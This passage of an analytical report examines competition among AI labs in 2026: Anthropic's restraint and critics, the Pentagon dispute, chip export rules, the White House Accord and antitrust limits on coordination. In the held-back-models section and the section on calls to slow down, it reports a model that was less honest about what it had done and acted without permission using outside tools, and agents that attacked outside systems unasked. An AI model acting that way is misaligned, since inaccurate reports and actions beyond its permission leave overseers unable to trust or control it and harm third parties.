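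Kaplan's reason holds only if rivals would carry on whether or not Anthropic held back. The denial about market pressure is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei said that month. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him describing "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work made even harder to bear. He had said earlier that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

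### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

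*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) names the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, as the organiser, but the centre's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says it joined the coalition. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its own condemnation the same day. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the joint statement and called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

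Anthropic's own documents support much of the factual case. The company has warned about recursive self-improvement, presented it to investors as central to the business, and dropped the promise to stop. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Kaplan discussed the change with a national magazine. Tegmark's comparison with other labs can't be checked, because Anthropic is the only one where METR has examined the pace of research from the inside. The claim that Anthropic uses safety as a brand is about its motives, and a company that sincerely believes its caution will fail unless it stays ahead could have acted the same way.

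Amodei defended that belief twelve days later in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also announced that Anthropic would delay its next model.

### Models the labs have held back

The clearest case of restraint came in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. OpenAI confirmed the decision, telling Ray (2026),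 in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the model had fallen short on safety.

Customers would notice faults like these, so commercial sense could explain much of the decision. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the danger fell mainly on people who aren't its customers.

A lab can also benefit from holding back a model, because its own researchers can still use it, as Anthropic's could with Mythos. Anthropic also let selected organisations, including Google and Microsoft, use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software.

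Anthropic probably lost more through an earlier decision. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. If habit matters as much for chatbots as for search engines, Anthropic may have lost much of the consumer market by waiting.

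Labs also do some safety work together. For tests published in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to models with some safeguards relaxed. Both learned about weaknesses in their own products without having to reveal how they trained them, and this kind of cooperation sets a lab back less than slowing down would.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

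He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment, and the evaluators have since started work. Their reports could make it harder for a lab to race in secret.

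Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported support from other large AI companies within two days. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. They also say more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing.

The leaders gave up almost nothing by making these endorsements. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that is ahead may even gain from a rule that slows everyone, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. In June Anthropic had likewise supported a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives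 drive the race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and argues that the industry shouldn't police itself.

On 30 November Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, though Mowshowitz read its October prospectus to mean that it would not. It delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

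### What restraint costs

The estimates by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much market share a lab loses from such a delay. If two equally good labs split a market evenly and one falls six weeks behind, its share drops from 50 to 42 percent at the measured rate of progress, or to 35 percent if progress is twice as fast.

OpenAI and Anthropic together sold $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 8 percentage points would be worth about $2 billion a quarter. A single delay would probably cost less, because customers take more than five weeks to make even half of such a switch, and a lab may make up some of the lost time before it releases the model. A lab that paused repeatedly would lose much more, since its lag would grow each time.

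Investors did not seem worried by Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors had thought that six weeks could decide who wins a monopoly, they should have sold. They may have expected rivals to slow down too, or decided that a safer model would be easier to sell. But share prices move for many reasons, and these shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

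Anthropic could also afford a delay. It had just raised $81 billion in a share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A start-up with six months of cash left could not have delayed so easily.

Caution can also hurt a firm politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring scrutiny or "disproportionate regulatory action". A prospectus has to list possible harms to the company, so the warning doesn't show how much business Anthropic has lost.

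### The race to the top

Amodei believes a safety-minded lab can use competition to make the whole industry safer, an idea he calls a race to the top. Rivals can adopt the safety methods the lab publishes, and they must improve their own practices to hire the same people. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

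He admits that the argument creates a conflict, because a leading lab has more influence over the others but also makes the whole field move faster. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, to stay true to its mission.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 75 percent with three. Gan calculates that chance as 1 − e^(−h), where h is the cumulative hazard, so a third lab raises h from about 0.76 to 1.39. If the labs kept to the same pace, the third lab's example would have to cut the hazard across the industry by about 45 percent to offset its own entry. Gan's inputs are assumptions, and the required cut would be smaller if a less careful lab would otherwise have entered instead.

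Some evidence suggests that labs imitate each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the later ones can't be credited to Anthropic's example alone. Labs can also copy weaker rules. More than one lab has adopted provisions for relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them, and a company that promises only to match its competitors doesn't give them a stricter standard to copy.

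In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects on moral grounds to lab leaders' argument that they can't stop the race, so they may as well run it more safely than others. He isn't sure whether this can justify building something that threatens everyone, but he is sure that anyone who builds it must do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. By that standard, calling for regulation is a start, but a leader who avoids plain answers about the danger is failing.

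Mowshowitz's verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) is more mixed. He credits Anthropic with making substantial sacrifices to take bold positions, but thinks it could be the best available lab and still not be good enough. Whether this is a serious criticism depends on how hard the safety problem is. If careful engineering can solve it, a somewhat more careful leader helps a lot. If it can't, a competitive Anthropic may mainly bring the danger sooner.

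Firms that compete over safety can also end up competing over slogans. In November 2026, when Altman and Meta's Wang publicly supported human control of AI, Amodei accused rivals of commercial and political posturing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) reports his complaint that the rivals' products automated work in much the same way as Anthropic's. If he is right, labs have learned that safety appeals to the public, but the public can't easily tell which lab is safer, so a race to the top needs outsiders who can check how safe each lab is.

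### Which motives fit the evidence

The hope of an enormous prize best explains the scale of spending. In September 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly. That reasoning makes sense only for someone who thinks coming late would be disastrous. But the prize need not be a monopoly. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and a third of that would also justify huge investments.

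Ordinary competition is enough to explain the rapid releases, price cuts and shorter tests. A frontier model's share of revenue halves in about twelve weeks, so a lab that stops releasing models soon loses business, even in a market that can support five labs. Amodei can therefore fear for Anthropic's survival without contradicting his forecast of three or four profitable labs.

Winner-take-all expectations better explain why labs pursue recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers recursive self-improvement dangerous, yet tells investors that the company will lose to rivals without it. A lab that expected to do well in third place would have less reason to take that risk. But the six-week delay suggests that Anthropic either doesn't think every week counts or doesn't act purely to win.

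Investors have less direct control at Anthropic than at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the company must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Investors have more power over a lab that constantly needs new money. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, led by SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure.

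National rivalry explains Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies, and Amodei's view that the United States can't simply stop and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. It doesn't explain why American labs poach each other's staff or stop serving each other, since they would share more if beating China were their main aim.

The founders of AI labs were ambitious and distrusted one another before there were profits to compete for. Emails from 2017, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show its co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worrying that Musk could gain absolute control over a future superintelligent system. They also reminded him that he had helped start OpenAI because he feared Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and Musk founded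 another competitor, xAI, in 2023. The founders of these labs worried at least as much about who would control the technology as about who would profit from it.

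## How governments are drawn into the competition

The founders of the AI labs feared that a rival would control a powerful technology, and governments fear the same of foreign powers and sometimes of the labs themselves. In 2025 and 2026 the US government bought the labs' models, offered the labs land, decided where chip makers could sell, and tried to shut one lab out of government business. Some of this happened because the market has few firms, but much of it would probably have happened even if there had been fifty labs.

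### Defence and civil contracts

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. $200 million is about one day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered civil agencies their assistants for $1, and Google charged 47 cents.

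Such prices make sense if officials tend to keep the product they learn first, as Google's users do. Defence work also has its own barrier to entry, because a lab needs security clearances and special data centres to serve classified networks. Anthropic began serving them in June 2024. In March 2026 Claude was still the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

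### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

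The company argued that AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. The administration replied that a supplier should not make military policy. Hegseth had also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production.

On 27 February Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth went further and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and rent computing power to Anthropic, so the order, taken literally, would have cut the lab off from most of its chips. OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon without the contract terms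 Anthropic had wanted, though it said its deal protected the same principles.

Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label publicly, according to CTV News. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the official letter as covering only customers who used Claude directly in work for the Pentagon, a much narrower scope than in Hegseth's post. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

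Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

| Government measure | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems under a 2018 procurement law | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld, 25 September |
| Supply-chain designation under an older law | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down, 27 August |
| Ban across the whole government | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |
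| Order that contractors end all business with Anthropic | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling, the Pentagon can reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but it can't use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them.

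The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. This reasoning could apply to any supplier whose software can refuse an instruction, including labs that have had no dispute with the Pentagon.

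On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

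The Pentagon moved its classified work off Anthropic's models before the courts had finished. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days had run out, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and the rest followed around the start of October. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake to depend on a single model because the leading lab changes so often. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Even a customer with unusually high switching costs could therefore replace the leading lab in about seven months.

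Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue that year, so the government's action did not determine which lab led the market. A lab with fewer private customers would have found it much harder to refuse the government.

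When Anthropic kept to its limits, the Pentagon changed suppliers. This also shows that one lab's refusal achieves little when its rivals can do the same work.

### Land, power and money

AI labs need electricity and building permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Trump backed more data centres in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). This help lowers costs for every company that can afford to build data centres, but does little for a start-up that rents its chips.

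Governments are more likely to favour a firm when they have a financial stake in it. In August 2025, the US government took an $8.9 billion stake in Intel, which it paid for mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It now gains if Intel wins orders, and it also decides where Intel's competitors may sell their chips.

No AI lab has received a comparable investment from Washington, but in October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit returns 35 percent of an investment, which would be $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project. In November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the word, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

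Lenders may charge a lab less interest if they suspect the government would rescue it, even if the government has promised nothing. Suppose they think a lab has a 10 percent chance of failing within a year and leaving them with nothing. If safe loans pay 5 percent, they need 16.7 percent from the lab to match that return on average. If they see a 50 percent chance that the government would rescue a failing lab, their chance of losing the money falls to 5 percent, and they need only 10.5 percent. On $100 billion of debt, the lab saves about $6 billion a year. It can then take more risk than a lab that lenders expect the government to let fail.

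David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered Friar by ruling out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier labs, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That reply is believable with five labs but would be much less so with one. Even now, the size of a lab's obligations also matters. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations are mostly promises to other companies, so its failure could hurt several cloud and data-centre firms at once.

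### Who may buy the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules are meant to slow Chinese military and AI development, but they also protect American labs by limiting Chinese competitors' compute.

The government has changed these rules often. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the administration had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share. These arrangements give the government a financial reason to permit exports it restricts on security grounds. A 25 percent share of $10 billion in sales, for example, would be $2.5 billion.

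Nvidia has lobbied for looser rules and Anthropic for tighter ones. Each would profit from the policy it recommends, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, which makes its concern about China more credible than its lobbying alone would.

Washington can restrict advanced chips because so few companies design and make them, though this concentration isn't the reason governments want the controls. If fifty firms in twenty countries made equivalent chips, the military reasons for the controls would be the same, but the controls would hardly work.

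### Campaign money and Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These are large sums in politics, but $125 million is less than a thousandth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

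The spending didn't reliably get results. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms, while pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so either side's advertising may have had little effect on the results.

Labs also write proposals that lawmakers consider. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes tests for severe risks, outside audits and conditions for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it for listing obligations without saying what must be in place for them to work.

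Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

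Sacks had accused Anthropic a year earlier of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company can do this by supporting rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. If audits cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab with $68 billion in annual sales would spend less than 0.1 percent of its sales on them, while a lab with $100 million would spend half.

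The leaked draft's requirements seem too light to keep many rivals out. Critics could more plausibly accuse Anthropic of protecting all the large labs, itself included, from stricter rules. A lab that expects to compete for years with two or three others has good reason to want a mild law that covers everyone, particularly if it replaces differing state rules. The draft also shows that a company can support regulation in public and still prefer a version that would rarely stop it.

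### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

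Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They look for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
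4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law later, but it creates no legal duties now. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

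Some of the accord's controls could help. An outside auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for executives to ignore than their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so customers and rivals may never learn that an auditor found a fault.

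The accord also sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop their models, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. A lab could comply fully and still release a more capable model every few weeks. The agreement had few downsides for the government, because Trump could show that he had acted on safety without giving up his opposition to new rules.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

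The labs might do better to agree on a slower pace, but doing so could break competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn deals to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

An agreement to slow down resembles a cartel in that the labs save money while customers wait longer for better models. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize gap of $400 billion. By the contest formula, each spends $100 billion and has an even chance of winning. If they agree to halve their spending, their chances stay even and each saves $50 billion. The agreement may also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but that risk is far harder for a judge to see than the delay.

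Two cases show the legal difficulty. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that competitors can't defend such an agreement by saying that competition itself is dangerous, which is much the same argument the labs would be making about AI.

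Common safety tests would be easier to defend. Gan notes that the Justice Department's guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. He thinks standards for safety and the pace of research can be distinguished from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. He also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings required by the accord could themselves raise antitrust concerns.

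Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of work. Two labs can test each other's models without a waiver, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but promising each other to delay their next models carries much more antitrust risk.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers may struggle to prove this, since companies can say similar things without an agreement. But antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and every private meeting about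 the pace of development could give them better evidence. The case may therefore discourage the labs from cooperating even if it fails.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter agreements that have little to do with safety. Guidance avoids that problem, but it only explains the regulators' views, and customers can still sue.

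The legally safest way for AI labs to coordinate their pace is through the government. In a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law doesn't stop competitors from lobbying together for a law. If Congress set a pace for everyone, a lab that kept to it would be obeying the law rather than colluding. So antitrust law gives even labs that dislike regulation a reason to ask for it.

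### China and the European Union

China's government supports AI without favoring any one lab. It set up a third state fund for the chip industry in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in 2025. It also controls what the labs may offer by requiring companies to register chatbots that can influence public opinion before releasing them. When the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy it, which helped domestic chip makers. No single firm dominates the Chinese market, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others kept undercutting each other's prices.

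The European Union has fewer leading labs to protect and has relied more on binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or about $2 billion for a company with sales of $68 billion. But the law doesn't limit the pace of development or apply to purely military uses.

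European governments have also defended local firms from regulation. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued against strict rules for general-purpose models. France wanted to help Mistral, and Germany had its own lab, Aleph Alpha. Both companies were behind American rivals, which was part of the reason governments protected them.

Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon dispute couldn't have happened the same way in Europe. Each member state buys its own weapons and military software, so no European defence minister has Hegseth's reach. The French defence ministry could drop a supplier, but it couldn't tell contractors across the EU to do the same.

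### National champions and binding rules

People who fear concentration argue that a dominant lab would become a national champion, a company that the government depends on and therefore protects. Officials would rescue the lab if it ran out of money and hesitate to enforce rules that might slow it down. This protection would let the lab borrow more cheaply, giving it a further advantage over smaller labs. Airbus shows that state support can keep a large firm in business for decades.

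The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, because the government attacked the lab that led its classified market. But it could do so because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available. If Claude had been the only adequate model, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's terms, use a worse system, or force Anthropic to comply. As the sole supplier, Anthropic would have had more power to refuse, but the government would also have had a stronger motive to take control of it.

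The opposite argument is that only governments can make every firm show restraint. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, the accord lets each company set its own pace, and firms that make a private agreement risk being sued. A law with penalties avoids all three problems. It would also be easier to enforce against four labs than forty, since inspectors would have fewer data centres and training runs to watch.

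However, a government that can make firms more careful can also make them less careful. The same government that asked labs in September to control their models had tried in February to make one of them drop its limits. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and a common argument against passing one is that the US could fall behind China. The case for state action therefore depends on what a particular government wants and whether it can verify what foreign labs do.

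In these arguments, people often blame market concentration for government involvement that has other causes. One way to separate the causes is to ask what governments would do if the market had fifty equally good labs.

| Government action | Would it happen with fifty labs? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Buying models for the armed forces | Yes | Military value |
| Demanding control over their military use | Yes, but labs could resist less | Military value |
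| Restricting exports of AI chips | Yes, if few firms still made the chips | Military value |
| Requiring safety tests | Yes, though enforcement would be harder | Danger to the public |
| Rescuing a failing lab | Much less likely | Concentration and large debts |
| Regulating a lab's prices | Very unlikely | Concentration |

Strong encryption is an earlier example of the first cause. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, although many companies and individual programmers could write it. The software had military value no matter who sold it. The same is true of an AI model that can find flaws in an enemy's computer networks, so armed forces would still be interested in such models if the largest labs were broken up.
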